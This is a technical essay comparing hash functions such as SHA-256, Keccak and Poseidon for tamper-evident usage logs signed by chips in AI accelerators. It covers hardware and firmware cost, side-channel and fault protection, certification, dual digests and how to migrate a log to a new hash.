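Many provers also use Poseidon to derive their random challenges. In *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026) tried to forge proofs by writing the verifier's checks and a shortened Poseidon as one system of equations. They obtained no meaningful forgery, even with very few rounds. That is mildly reassuring, but they tried to solve the equations with general-purpose software, so their failure is weak evidence that a better method would also fail.

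In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *Poseidon Short Term Grants* (2026) invited proposals on a list of open problems in Poseidon's security. According to Khovratovich's slides, Graz University of Technology is to work on one of them by extending the Gröbner basis analysis to every combination of full and partial rounds and building software that calculates the security margin. Without such a tool, a designer who wants more protection has to judge how many rounds to add. Four more full rounds at width 5 would raise a record from 300 R1CS constraints to only 360. But the result would no longer be standard Poseidon, and the chip maker would have to generate and publish new constants.

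## Building each hash into a chip

The chip that writes the log computes each hash without generating a proof, so constraint counts are irrelevant to its design. The hardware ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking by constraint count. A Keccak circuit fits into a few thousand logic elements, and dedicated circuits for SHA-256 or Keccak can hash a record in under a microsecond. MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon need either large multipliers or a slow program on a small processor.

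But few logs need that speed. Even an ordinary Poseidon program on a small processor takes perhaps 50 milliseconds per record, and a chip might write one record a minute. The hash's speed matters less than how much new hardware or firmware the maker has to design, test and certify for it.

### Logic gates and multipliers

A basic SHA-256 circuit performs one of the 64 steps in each clock cycle. It stores about 1,024 bits: the eight working words, the eight words carried between blocks and the latest sixteen words of the schedule. Addition is the slowest part, because carries must pass through a sum of seven words before the cycle ends.

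Keccak has no carries, so a circuit can complete a round in one cycle and the permutation in 24. Its main hardware requirement is storage for the 1,600-bit state. *Lightweight Unified Sha-3/Shake Architecture with a Fault-Resilient State* (2025) describes an engine with 1,645 one-bit flip-flops, so the state accounts for nearly all of them.

The three algebraic hashes need a circuit that multiplies two field elements and reduces the product modulo p. Division is slow in hardware, so designers often use Barrett reduction, which multiplies by a stored reciprocal instead. For example, to reduce 77 × 89 = 6,853 modulo 101, the circuit multiplies 6,853 by 162, which is 2¹⁴/101 rounded down, and drops the last 14 bits. This gives 67 as an estimate of the quotient, so the remainder is 6,853 − 67 × 101 = 86. Sometimes the estimate is slightly low and the circuit has to subtract 101 once more.

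*AMAZE* (2024), a MiMC accelerator for the 254-bit field of BN254, does modular multiplication with three large integer multipliers in a row. Each modular multiplication takes 12 cycles, but the circuit can start a new one every cycle. For devices without built-in multipliers, the design offers a circuit that only adds and doubles, which takes 254 cycles per multiplication. With the faster circuit, the 91 rounds of x⁷ take 4,823 cycles, or 53 per round. Most of each round is spent on four multiplications that must run one after another.

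Rescue takes much longer. *Gotta Hash 'Em All! Accelerating Hash Functions for Zero-Knowledge Proof Applications* (Sheybani, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents HashEmAll, a collection of designs that includes Rescue-Prime built from the same kind of multiplier. Each fifth root takes about 380 multiplications, one after another. Each multiplication takes 13 cycles, including one to move the data, so the roots take about 69,000 cycles over the 14 rounds of this version. A second multiplier working in parallel can reduce this to about 46,000, but the squarings still have to run in sequence.

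A larger field needs a much larger multiplier. On an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure, designers build multipliers from ready-made blocks called DSPs. HashEmAll's two Rescue designs, with three and six modular multipliers, use 1,761 and 3,522 DSPs, or 587 per multiplier. Campa and colleagues needed only three DSPs for a 31-bit multiplier and twelve for a 64-bit one.

Most of this gap comes from multiplication and modular reduction. A 254-bit number is about eight times as long as a 31-bit one, so multiplying two of them takes about 67 times as many small multiplications, and Barrett reduction triples that. Small-field primes have a form that lets the circuit reduce with shifts and additions instead.

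A small field needs a wider state, and so more multiplications, but this offsets little of the saving. Poseidon at width 16 over BabyBear, the field modulo 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, uses 564 multiplications in its S-boxes, compared with 243 at width 3 over a 254-bit field. The 564 small multiplications need about 1% as many DSPs as the 243 large ones.

### What roots of trust already contain

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance, which publishes it, says it stores measurements of the code a chip boots and reports them in signed statements. According to the *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, version 2.1 has cores for SHA-256, SHA-512, SHA-3 and HMAC, which combines a hash with a secret key. The SHA-3 core is new in that version, so a chip maker using an earlier one would have to compute SHA3-256 in firmware or add a core. None of Caliptra's cores computes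 MiMC, Rescue or Poseidon.

OpenTitan, another open root of trust, has a similar set of hash blocks. lowRISC's *Security IP* lists one block for SHA-2 and HMAC, and another for SHA-3 and its keyed version, KMAC. Caliptra's designers adapted their SHA-3 core from the KMAC block. OpenTitan's *KMAC HWIP Technical Specification* records that this block was part of the Earl Grey 1.0.0 chip design sent for manufacture.

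It is harder to find out what hash hardware a particular AI accelerator contains. AMD and Nvidia helped found the Caliptra project, but this doesn't show which of their products use it. The H100's signed firmware and attestation both depend on a hash, but a designer can't infer from those features alone which hash core the chip has, or whether new firmware could use it to write a log. The maker would have to answer both questions.

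Designers of digital identity wallets have faced the same choice between existing hardware and a hash that is quick to prove. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) measured about 0.3 seconds on a laptop to prove a credential based on Poseidon. With SHA-256 and a signature scheme that the secure chips in existing devices support, proving took around five seconds or more. The paper still describes this as acceptable, and proving for a quarterly audit can take much longer than a wallet user would wait.

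### Comparing the published designs

FPGA designers report area in DSPs and in look-up tables (LUTs), each of which computes a small logic function. The table lists some published designs. CAST, which sells ready-made cores, counts area in ALMs, a larger unit than the LUT. It notes that its clock rates are not the highest possible.

| Design | Field and width | Logic | DSPs | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
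| SHA-3/SHAKE engine, unprotected | Bits | 3,566 LUTs | None | 20 MHz |
| SHA-3, CAST on Agilex | Bits | 4,087 ALMs | None | 500 MHz |
| Rescue-Prime, HashEmAll, small | 254-bit, 3 | 128,519 LUTs | 1,761 | 100 MHz |
| Rescue-Prime, HashEmAll, fast | 254-bit, 3 | 161,644 LUTs | 3,522 | 100 MHz |
| Poseidon, Campa and colleagues | 31-bit, 16 | 665,775 LUTs | 1,692 | 400 MHz |
| Poseidon2, Campa and colleagues | 31-bit, 16 | 399,479 LUTs | 2,043 | 415 MHz |
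| Poseidon2, Campa and colleagues | 64-bit, 8 | 517,661 LUTs | 4,128 | 456 MHz |

The Poseidon designs look larger than the Rescue design because Campa and colleagues built separate hardware for every round. Their BabyBear core has a multiplier for each of the 564 multiplications in the S-boxes, and each multiplier uses three DSPs. The core can start a new hash every cycle and completes 400 million hashes a second, compared with 17,840 for the small Rescue design.

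This Poseidon core has about 23,000 times the throughput per DSP, but much of that gap does not come from the choice between Poseidon and Rescue. The smaller multiplier contributes a factor of about 200 and the faster clock a factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from using fewer multiplier operations per hash. Campa and colleagues timed the hashes in software over the same 31-bit field (KoalaBear) and at the same width (16). Rescue-Prime took 9.2 microseconds, Poseidon 1.0 and Poseidon2 0.6.

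Even a fair throughput comparison would mislead the designer of a log, because each hash in a chain needs the previous one's output, so only one can be computed at a time. HashEmAll has a published average of 56 microseconds per hash because it works on 13 independent hashes at once. A single Rescue permutation takes 13 times as long, about 0.73 milliseconds, which agrees with the 69,000 cycles calculated above plus some for the other steps. A chain would also leave nearly all of the unrolled Poseidon core idle.

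The time to hash one record is a better measure. The next table uses the same 352-bit record as before, which takes two calls for every hash except SHA3-256. The OpenTitan figures are the permutation time plus 17 cycles for loading the input. "Masked" designs are protected against attacks that use power measurements.

| Hash | Design | Cycles per record | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Caliptra, controlled by hardware | 158 | 0.40 µs |
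| SHA-256 | Caliptra, controlled by firmware | 1,355 | 3.4 µs |
| SHA3-256 | OpenTitan, unmasked | 41 | 0.41 µs |
| SHA3-256 | OpenTitan, masked | 113 | 1.1 µs |
| Poseidon, 31-bit | Campa and colleagues | 2,482 | 6.2 µs |
| Poseidon2, 31-bit | Campa and colleagues | 3,272 | 7.9 µs |
| MiMC, 254-bit | AMAZE | 9,646 | 75 µs |
| Rescue-Prime, 254-bit | HashEmAll, fast | 95,000 | 0.95 ms |
| Rescue-Prime, 254-bit | HashEmAll, small | 146,000 | 1.5 ms |

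The clock rates differ (400 MHz for Caliptra, 100 MHz for OpenTitan and HashEmAll), and a custom chip would run the FPGA designs faster, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the range of more than 3,000 to one. The two Caliptra rows also show that the processor can take much longer to move the data than the core takes to hash it.

The table has no row for Poseidon over a 254-bit field. Each of Poseidon's 65 rounds would need three multiplications in a row for the S-box and one more for the matrix. With AMAZE's multiplier, that comes to about 3,400 cycles per permutation, or perhaps 4,000 if all the elements share one multiplier, so Poseidon would be about as fast as MiMC. According to *AMAZE*, an earlier Poseidon accelerator called TRIDENT needs a lot of power and logic.

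Chips that generate proofs can save area by running the hash on modular multipliers they already have for other parts of the proof. *ZKPU* (2026), a design for a proof accelerator, runs Poseidon this way and adds only minor control logic. Campa and colleagues found that in such shared designs, Poseidon's and Poseidon2's partial rounds keep only 6% to 20% of the multipliers busy.

An AI accelerator has thousands of multipliers, but they are built for low-precision matrix arithmetic and run the owner's programs. The log's hash has to run inside the root of trust, where the owner cannot interfere with it.

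### Poseidon on a small processor

A chip can compute Poseidon in firmware, which requires no new hardware. At width 3, one permutation takes 828 multiplications, with 243 for the S-boxes and 585 for the matrix (nine in each of the 65 rounds). A 32-bit processor has to build each 255-bit multiplication from more than a hundred smaller ones. If each 255-bit multiplication takes 1,000 cycles, the permutation takes about 8 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

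Measurements on real hardware suggest that this is somewhat optimistic. The zkmcu project runs proof verifiers on a $7 microcontroller at 150 MHz. Its *Benchmarks* reports that multiplying a point on the BN254 curve by a number takes 62 milliseconds, or 9.3 million cycles. The usual method takes 254 point doublings and about 127 point additions. Each doubling takes roughly 7 field multiplications and each addition roughly 16. That makes about 3,800 field multiplications, so each one takes about 2,400 cycles, including overhead. At that rate, Poseidon would take 20 milliseconds at 100 MHz. zkmcu used a general Rust library, and code tuned for the processor should be faster.

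A desktop measurement supports the same range. Documentation on docs.rs for a Poseidon library gives 22 microseconds for one hash at width 3 over BN254 on a Ryzen 9 5950X, or 90 to 130 cycles per multiplication. A 32-bit processor needs about four times as many word multiplications, so it would take 360 to 520 cycles at the same efficiency, but small processors are usually less efficient.

The table applies both estimates to a whole usage record at 100 MHz.

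| Function | Multiplications per record | At 1,000 cycles each | At 2,400 cycles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMC, x⁷ | 728 | 7 ms | 17 ms |
| Poseidon, width 3 | 1,656 | 17 ms | 40 ms |
| Poseidon, width 5 | 2,000 | 20 ms | 48 ms |
| Rescue, width 5 | 19,800 | 0.20 s | 0.48 s |
| Rescue, width 3 | 37,600 | 0.38 s | 0.90 s |

With one record a minute, Poseidon at width 5 would occupy the processor for less than 0.1% of the time. The slowest version of Rescue would take only 1.5%. Rewriting Poseidon's partial rounds, as its designers suggest, would make it even faster.

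Small fields are easier for a small processor because each element fits in one 32-bit word. In zkmcu's *PQ-Semaphore at 128-bit on a $7 microcontroller* (2026), verifying one proof over BabyBear took 1,066 milliseconds. In that time the verifier computed at least 640 Poseidon2 permutations (64 queries with about ten hashes each) and did other work, so each permutation took less than 1.7 milliseconds.

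zkmcu had predicted that switching to the 64-bit Goldilocks field would make verification faster, and it took 87% longer. The explanation it gives is that most of the time goes into hashing, and that a 32-bit processor needs several instructions for each 64-bit operation. A verifier based on the bit-based hash BLAKE3 took about half as long as the one based on Poseidon2.

Speed does matter in two situations, one of which is a much more detailed log. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of ten kernels a second, each with a kilobyte of description, Poseidon at width 3 would need about 17 calls to hash each description. By the slower estimate, a 100 MHz processor would take 3.4 seconds to hash each second of logging. Caliptra's SHA-256 core, controlled by firmware, takes 8,761 cycles to hash a kilobyte, so at 400 MHz the same log would take up about 0.02% of its time.

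The other is a power failure. If the chip has to add one last record to the chain before a capacitor runs out, a hash that takes half a second needs a much larger capacitor than one that takes a few microseconds.

### The effort of getting it right

A chipmaker who chooses SHA-256 can reuse a core that others have already tested. Caliptra 1.0, for example, includes an existing open-source SHA-256 core, according to CHIPS Alliance's integration specification. To implement Poseidon in fixed logic, the chipmaker would have to build and verify a new multiplier, a controller and a store of constants.

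Checking the constants alone takes some work. Poseidon adds 195 constants of 255 bits at width 3, or about 6 KB, and about 11 KB of constants at width 5. Poseidon2 at width 16 over KoalaBear needs 148 constants, which take less than 600 bytes, and SHA-256 has 64 constants that take 256 bytes. All are small compared with the 256 KiB that Caliptra reserves for instructions. But one wrong bit would make the chip compute a different function, and a standard proving circuit would reject every digest. The prover could copy the error into its circuit, but the log would then rely on a function that cryptanalysts had not studied.

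zkmcu's *Poseidon2 over BabyBear, audit findings* describes how the project checked the constants in the Plonky3 library before using them in firmware. It took about 700 lines of new code to derive everything from scratch. Most of the results matched, but there was one real finding that the project's developer would not have noticed from reading the Poseidon2 paper.

Least Authority's *Mina Ledger Application Final Audit Report* (2021), an earlier review of Poseidon on a hardware wallet, found similar gaps. It advised the developers to add tests for the Poseidon code, explain their choice of round numbers, and make the security of the matrix easy to verify. A chip maker would have to take the same steps before manufacture, partly to show that nobody chose the constants maliciously. Once the constants are in fixed logic, correcting them means making a new chip.

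### Leakage through power consumption

A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it processes, so someone who records that consumption over many operations can sometimes recover a secret key. The chip's owner has little reason to attack a usage log's hash this way, because the owner normally receives the records anyway. The signing key needs protection whichever hash the log uses.

Caliptra's designers apply similar reasoning to their own hash cores. They add no protection to plain SHA-256. They do not require it for SHA-3 because its inputs in Caliptra are not secret or because hardening would not help. HMAC processes a secret key, so they mask it, which adds about 10% to its running time.

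Masking splits each secret into random parts. A bit *a* becomes two bits whose XOR is *a*, and the circuit works on the parts separately, so the power consumed at any moment depends on a random value. XOR is simple to mask, but each AND needs extra gates and fresh random bits. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* reports that masking lengthens the Keccak permutation from 24 cycles to 96 and more than doubles the area of the round logic. The core waits if the random bits arrive late.

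Poseidon can split its elements in the same way, with addition modulo p in place of XOR. For example, 37 could be split into 60 and 78 modulo 101. The circuit can apply the matrix to each part separately, which doubles the work of that step, but multiplying two secrets takes four products instead of one. By this count, a masked permutation at width 3 needs about 2,100 multiplications instead of 828. The chip would still have ample time to do this for a log, but someone would have to design the masked version and test it on the actual chip.

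A designer should consider masking if the chip keeps its records sealed from the owner, or if another party with access to the machine might learn the owner's records from its power use. In either case, masking the hash core alone would not be enough. In OpenTitan, for example, software can only send unmasked messages to the core, so a record could leak on its way to the core.

### Faults that the owner can cause

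The owner also controls the power supply and can disturb it to try to make the chip skip an instruction or store a wrong value. Corrupting the hash itself achieves little, because the chip then signs a digest that does not match the true record, and the owner must still solve a preimage problem to find a false record that does.

A fault just before the hash is more useful to the owner. If the chip hashes an empty or outdated count instead of the new one, it produces a correct digest of a false record. The owner can then give a valid proof of a total that is too low. No choice of hash function prevents this, so the path from the meter to the hash core needs as much protection as the core.

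OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists a fatal alert in the Keccak block for faults on the bus that carries the data, errors in the message and round counters, and invalid states in the block's controllers. This is a useful defence because the block cannot recover from such an alert, so one such induced fault would stop it. The block also has interfaces through which other hardware can request a hash directly. A maker could add one for the meters, so that neither a processor fault nor compromised firmware could alter a count on its way to the hash.

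Protecting the stored state takes more area. In *Lightweight Unified Sha-3/Shake Architecture with a Fault-Resilient State*, the unprotected engine uses 3,566 LUTs and the largest protected version uses 6,738, while flip-flops rise only from 1,645 to 1,996. Firmware can check for faults without adding area by computing each digest twice and comparing the results, but an attacker who can cause the same fault twice would still get past this check. The zkmcu project has not analysed its firmware for power leakage or faults, so its timings apply to unprotected code.

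### Certification and the choice of firmware or fixed logic

NIST has approved SHA-256 and SHA-3 as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), but not MiMC, Rescue or Poseidon. This matters to buyers who require cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140-3. Laboratories test approved functions against official test vectors, and the validation programme treats data protected only by unapproved cryptography as unprotected. A chip with Poseidon could still be validated for its other functions, including the signature, but the certificate would not cover the hash chain, so the buyer would have to rely on a separate review.

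If a maker chooses an algebraic hash, firmware is usually the better place for it. Firmware needs no new silicon, it is fast enough for a record every minute, and the maker can correct mistakes after the chip has shipped. Caliptra's 32-bit processor has a hardware multiplier and enough memory for the program and its constants. Fixed logic makes more sense for frequent records or for a chip that must finish a hash on very little stored energy.

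Fixed logic is more secure than firmware in one way, because a malicious update can't change it. A verifier who relies on firmware has to know which version wrote each part of the log. A root of trust can report this in signed measurements, but the verifier must also trust whoever approves the updates.

Some chips offer an option between adding new hardware and running the hash on the main processor. OpenTitan includes OTBN, a programmable coprocessor for the large numbers used in signatures. It works on 256-bit values, so it could run Poseidon over BN254 or BLS12-381 much faster than the main processor. Caliptra's elliptic-curve core is dedicated to one 384-bit curve, so it is unlikely to help.

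## Deciding which digest the chip signs and how the hash can be replaced

Owners can change their provers and servers every year, but nobody can redo the chip's signatures, and a verifier may still rely in 2035 on a chain head signed in 2027. The designer has to decide which digest the chip signs and what to do when confidence in that digest's hash function declines.

The chip can sign a standard digest, a Poseidon digest, a standard digest that a server later converts to Poseidon, or one digest of each kind. In every case the verifier has to trust the meter and the signing key.

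### A standard digest, recomputed in every proof

The chip computes its chain with SHA-256 or SHA3-256 and signs the head hₙ together with the number of records. For each claim, the owner's server proves that the hidden records produce hₙ and satisfy the claim, which requires recomputing every hash in the chain within each proof.

The verifier relies on the standard hash and the proof system. The chip needs only a hash core, which its root of trust may already have, and firmware that uses it. Breaking Poseidon may force the owner to change provers but doesn't affect the log. If someone breaks the standard hash, the signed heads no longer guarantee that the records are unaltered. The chip's signatures and firmware checks may also be unsafe, since they often use the same hash.

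Ethereum's researchers have now made a similar choice. After the Ethereum Foundation dropped Poseidon in August, they compared five candidates and recommended Keccak-256 on 24 November (Danga 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They wanted the largest public body of cryptanalysis and a very wide security margin. Ethereum also already uses Keccak-256, so its software would not need a third general-purpose hash. BLAKE3 is faster to prove, but they rejected it because it has only seven rounds and has been studied less. Their prover can handle more than 500,000 Keccak permutations a second. If 100,000 chips each wrote one record an hour, they would produce 216 million records in 90 days, and proving the hashing for those records at that rate would take about seven minutes.

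### Poseidon throughout

If the chip computes and signs a Poseidon chain, the proof for each claim has to cover only Poseidon hashes. The chip needs Poseidon firmware, which takes tens of milliseconds per record, and the verifier has to trust Poseidon's constants as well as the hash itself.

The log has no fallback if Poseidon fails, because every signed head depends on it. The log is also tied to one field. *Poseidon(2)b* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2025) presents versions of Poseidon and Poseidon2 for binary fields, but installing one would help only with new records.

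### Converting a standard log once

The chip can sign a standard digest and leave Poseidon to a server:

1. The server hashes the chip's records again with Poseidon and publishes the resulting digest, p.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that one set of hidden records produces both the signed head hₙ and p.
3. The verifier checks this proof once and stores p beside hₙ.
4. For each later claim, the owner proves only that the records behind p satisfy it.

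A copy with an altered record would fail at step 2, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the server. The owner has to trust the server with the records, and would probably run it.

The server must not be able to add values of its choice to the copy. Otherwise the owner could search for a collision in advance, then use the true version for the conversion and the false one for later claims. If the copy contains only what the chip wrote, the owner has to find a second preimage. The server doesn't need to add random values to keep the copy secret, because the records already contain the chip's random values.

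A server can also arrange the copy as a hash tree. A tree of 216 million records has 28 levels, so proving a claim about one record takes about 28 hashes. A proof from a chain may have to cover up to 2,160 hashes, which is one chip's whole log. This is a reason to make a copy, but not to use Poseidon for it, because the server could also build the tree with Keccak.

If Poseidon fails, the verifier discards p and the owner converts the original log again using another hash. The owner must also re-prove any claims the verifier accepted after the attack became possible. If the standard hash fails, p still commits the owner to the records, provided the verifier checked the conversion before the failure.

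### How many claims repay the conversion

At the published speeds of BinarySpartan and Plonky3, proving a claim about all 216 million records takes about 2.5 core-hours with a Keccak log and 0.6 with a Poseidon2 copy, so each claim proved after the conversion saves about 1.9 core-hours. Converting the log to Poseidon2 takes much longer than proving an ordinary claim because the proof has to cover both hashes. Plonky3 is slow at Keccak, and BinarySpartan would have to compute Poseidon2 bit by bit.

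With Plonky3, the conversion takes about 150 core-hours and saves that much computing time after 78 claims. At Plonky3's best published rates, which it reaches at other batch sizes, the conversion breaks even after about 50 claims.

In a binary field, computing the cubes in one Poseidon2 permutation at width 16 takes 296 multiplications of 31-bit numbers. Each multiplication needs 961 ANDs to multiply the bits and about as many more to add up the results. Two permutations per record therefore need about 1.1 million ANDs, as many as 29 Keccak permutations. At that rate, the conversion would take at least 76 core-hours, and recovering them would take at least 40 claims. The rest of Poseidon2's arithmetic would raise both numbers.

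A designer could probably do much better by letting each prover handle the hash it is good at and linking the two proofs with a fingerprint. After the server has published p, the verifier picks a random number z. Each proof then shows the value of

r₁ + r₂z + r₃z² + …

for the records behind its own digest. Modulo 101 with z = 3, for example, the records 40 and 90 give 40 + 270 = 7, while a false log with 4 and 90 gives 72. In a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, two different logs would almost never match.

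The binary-field prover has to compute this fingerprint in bits. That takes roughly 60,000 ANDs per record, or about 1.6 Keccak permutations. The whole conversion would take about seven core-hours, which the computing time it saves would offset after four claims. However, the fingerprint reveals something about the records unless the prover masks it, and someone would have to design and review the combined protocol.

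| Way of proving the conversion | Core-hours | Claims to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Both hashes in Plonky3 | About 150 | 78 |
| Both hashes in a binary field | At least 76 | At least 40 |
| One prover for each hash, linked by a fingerprint | About 7 | About 4 |

These numbers apply if the verifier accepts proofs from a new binary-field system. A cautious verifier might insist on an established prime-field prover. Every claim about the Keccak log would then take about 150 core-hours, and the conversion would save computing time overall from the second claim onward.

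If a regulator asks for one total each quarter, the owner would never make 78 claims about the same 90 days, and has to convert each quarter's records separately. Conversion makes more sense if several governments ask different questions about the same log, or if the audit has to run on an established zkVM. Even 150 core-hours of work takes only a little over an hour on a 128-core server, so most owners could run any of these options.

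### Signing two digests

The chip can also keep two chains over the same records, one with each hash, and sign both heads in one statement. Similarly, Ethereum's researchers were weighing whether to register validators, who vote on new blocks, under several hash functions from the start, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum researchers lay out post quantum key registry*. The candidates were Poseidon, BLAKE3 and SHA-3.

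If the chip signs both digests, the conversion proof is unnecessary because the signature already connects them. But the verifier then has to trust the chip to put the same record into both chains. An owner who can cause a fault between the two computations might get a true SHA-256 chain and a false Poseidon chain.

The second digest protects the log's integrity only if the verifier checks it. Suppose the owner breaks Poseidon and finds a false log whose Poseidon head matches the signed one. The false log's SHA-256 head won't match the signed one, but a verifier who asks only for a Poseidon proof will accept the log.

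To check both digests, the verifier can ask for two separate proofs of the same claim, one for each digest. The proofs don't need to be linked, because as long as one of the hashes is secure, its proof must use the true records, so the claim is true. For the 216 million records, with Keccak as the standard hash, both proofs together take about 3.1 core-hours, a quarter more than the Keccak proof alone. The added Poseidon proof protects against a failure of Keccak. If only Poseidon failed, the Keccak proof would be enough by itself.

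A verifier might check Poseidon routinely and ask for the standard proof when the stakes are high or new attacks appear. This works only if the owner has kept the records, so the agreement between the owner and the verifier should require the owner to keep them.

A pair of 256-bit digests, one from each hash chain, is roughly as strong as the better hash alone, not as strong as a 512-bit digest. An owner who could influence what the chip records and easily find collisions in one of the hashes could prepare two versions of each of 128 consecutive records, so that both versions lead to the same digest in that chain. This gives 2¹²⁸ possible logs with the same head in that chain, enough to expect two that also have the same head in the other. Testing them takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly as many as finding a collision in the better hash alone.

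Hashing the Poseidon head with SHA-256 and signing only the result doesn't protect against a Poseidon collision, because two logs with the same Poseidon head would still have the same SHA-256 digest.

A second digest can only weaken secrecy. If someone learns how to recover information about a record from its Poseidon digest, the SHA-256 digest beside it doesn't stop them, so the records are only as well hidden as the weaker hash allows. A designer can reduce the exposure by having the chip sign a separate SHA-256 commitment to each head, each made with its own random value. The owner then opens only the commitment that a claim needs, and the other head stays hidden.

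The table summarises what each arrangement requires and what remains if one hash fails.

| What the chip signs | What the chip needs | What the owner proves | If Poseidon fails | If the standard hash fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard digest | Standard hash core | Standard hash, for every claim | Log unaffected | Old heads unreliable |
| Poseidon digest | Poseidon firmware | Poseidon, for every claim | Old heads unreliable | Log unaffected |
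| Standard digest, converted later | Standard hash core | Both hashes once, then Poseidon | Convert again | Earlier conversions still hold |
| Both digests | Core and firmware | Either or both, for every claim | Use the standard digest | Use the Poseidon digest |

Signing only the standard digest is the best choice for most logs, because a server can add a Poseidon copy years later without any change to the chip. Signing a second digest is worth the extra firmware mainly when the log has to outlast a possible failure of SHA-256 or Keccak. In that case, SHA-256 and SHA3-256 would be a better pair than either with Poseidon, because they have little in common internally and Caliptra 2.1 has cores for both.

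### Buterin's case against building in one version

Ethereum's developers argued for years about whether to make Poseidon a precompile, a function built into the software every participant runs, so that programs can call it cheaply. EIP-5988 proposed this in November 2022 and is now marked stagnant. In February 2026 the developer Ameen Soleimani complained about the delay. U.Today's *Ethereum Missing Key Element 'Poseidon Hash' in zkEVM Privacy Push, Developer Claims* (2026) reports his argument that Solana, Starknet and Stellar already had the function and that private transactions on Ethereum would stay too expensive without it.

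Buterin had supported research on Poseidon. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum considers Poseidon hash to boost zero-knowledge proof efficiency* describes a post urging cryptographers to join the Foundation's security programme. But he opposed a precompile because the programme had found problems in Poseidon2. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* recounts the reply that if Ethereum had already built in one version, its users would have had to move off it. Every new implementation of Ethereum would still have had to include the old, unused precompile.

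Khovratovich estimates that the attack on Poseidon2 can skip about t/4 full rounds in a state of t elements, or four of the eight at width 16. Six months after Buterin's reply, the Foundation dropped Poseidon from its plans. But the delay left the applications Soleimani wanted to support without an efficient hash.

A Poseidon circuit in fixed logic would put a chip maker in the same position. The maker could leave it out of the next chip, but could not remove it from chips already sold. If the hash runs in firmware, the maker can replace it on those chips too, though verifiers still have to support every hash version a chip has used for as long as they need its log.

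According to White, nobody could repair the privacy service Tornado Cash after the warning about BN254, because its programs are permanent. Its users could withdraw their money, but a verifier has no similar way to stop relying on a signed head, because the records behind it describe past events.

### Naming the hash in every record

Every record and every signed head should contain an identifier for the hash function. If the identifier appeared only in the owner's files, the owner could claim after an attack that an old log had used the broken function. The copy in the signed head matters most, because the verifier reads it before computing anything. One byte can identify 256 versions, and in the KoalaBear field this byte brings a 352-bit record to 360 bits, which exactly fill the record's twelve field elements.

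"Poseidon" is too vague to use as an identifier. The forum post *Poseidon2b is secure!* argues that nobody can call a hash family secure without specifying the field, width, capacity, rounds, matrices and mode. Its example has a 128-bit binary field, width 4, a capacity of two elements, the S-box x⁷, and 8 full and 58 partial rounds. The identifier should point to a published file with all of these details, along with the constants, the record encoding and test vectors. Even for standard hashes, it has to distinguish SHA3-256 from the Keccak-256 that Ethereum uses.

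Perrin adds that the matrix and the round constants must come as a bundle, so that nobody can combine a matrix from one set with constants from another. Jo's collisions show why, since they needed a matrix matched to the constants. A single identifier for the whole file prevents such mixing, and publishing a standard digest of the file with the identifier prevents later changes.

The format should also allow longer digests, because a quantum computer could in theory find a collision in an n-bit hash in about 2^(n/3) steps, as *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* notes. That is about 2⁸⁵ steps for a 256-bit hash, though the computer would need a huge quantum memory.

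Identifiers allow a chip to change its hash, but they also allow an owner to keep using an old one. Web encryption, for example, continued to use the RC4 cipher until a ban in 2015, five years after Intel's processors began to include fast instructions for its replacement. The verifier therefore needs a list of accepted identifiers with an end date for each.

### Re-anchoring old heads

Changing the hash protects new records, but old records still depend on the old hash, so they need a digest from the new hash before anyone can forge them.

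When the hash is replaced, the new hash N has to cover the records themselves, along with the old head and its signature. Hashing only the old head hₙ is not enough. If an attacker can find two logs with the same hₙ, one with a count of 900 and one with a count of 100, N(hₙ) is the same for both, so a verifier can't use it to tell which log is true.

If the chip still works, it can read its old records from the owner's disk, check that they reproduce the old head, hash them again with the new function and sign the result. This doesn't require a zero-knowledge proof. A chip that has logged hourly for five years has 43,800 records. Hashing them once takes about 0.15 seconds with Caliptra's SHA-256 core under firmware control, or 15 to 35 minutes with Poseidon in firmware.

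Some chips will have failed or been scrapped by then. A server can compute the new digest for these chips and prove that it covers the same records as the old one, as in the conversion to Poseidon. The verifier should check that proof while the old hash is still secure, because once it is broken, a valid proof might describe a forged log.

Collision attacks on a hash usually appear before second-preimage attacks, which gives some warning. But an owner who knew of a collision attack before anyone published it may already have used it on the log. Re-anchoring when estimates of the hash's security begin to fall is therefore safer than waiting for a practical collision.

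Someone other than the owner must also date the new digest. Otherwise an owner who breaks the old hash in 2035 could make a false log, re-anchor it, and claim it dates from 2030. A regulator who received the digest in 2030 can rely on its own copy, but other parties need a timestamp from a service they trust, or publication somewhere the owner can't alter. The owner can put the digests of 100,000 chips into one hash tree and timestamp its 32-byte root. Proving that a chip's digest is in the tree then takes 17 other digests, or 544 bytes.

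Bitcoin faces a related problem with old wallets that quantum computers may one day open. The Defiant describes a proposal by Dan Robinson of the investment firm Paradigm for timestamps that would let owners prove they controlled a wallet before that happened, without moving the coins. Evidence for a log must also exist before the attack.

### Moving the chips to a new hash

Replacing the hash on 100,000 chips takes time, and doing the steps in the wrong order could interrupt the log. Ethereum's developers plan to spread a similar change over several upgrades. In *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues propose that validators register their new keys long before they sign with them. This would let operators handle sensitive keys without rushing and give developers time to settle the cryptography.

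A chip maker can follow the same pattern:

1. The maker distributes firmware that contains the new hash, while the chips continue to sign the old chain.
2. The chips sign both chains for some months, and verifiers test their software on the new one.
3. The chips and servers re-anchor the old records.
4. Each chip ends its old chain and starts the new one from N(old identifier, new identifier, n, hₙ), so that no records can disappear between the two.
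5. The verifier stops accepting new heads with the old identifier.

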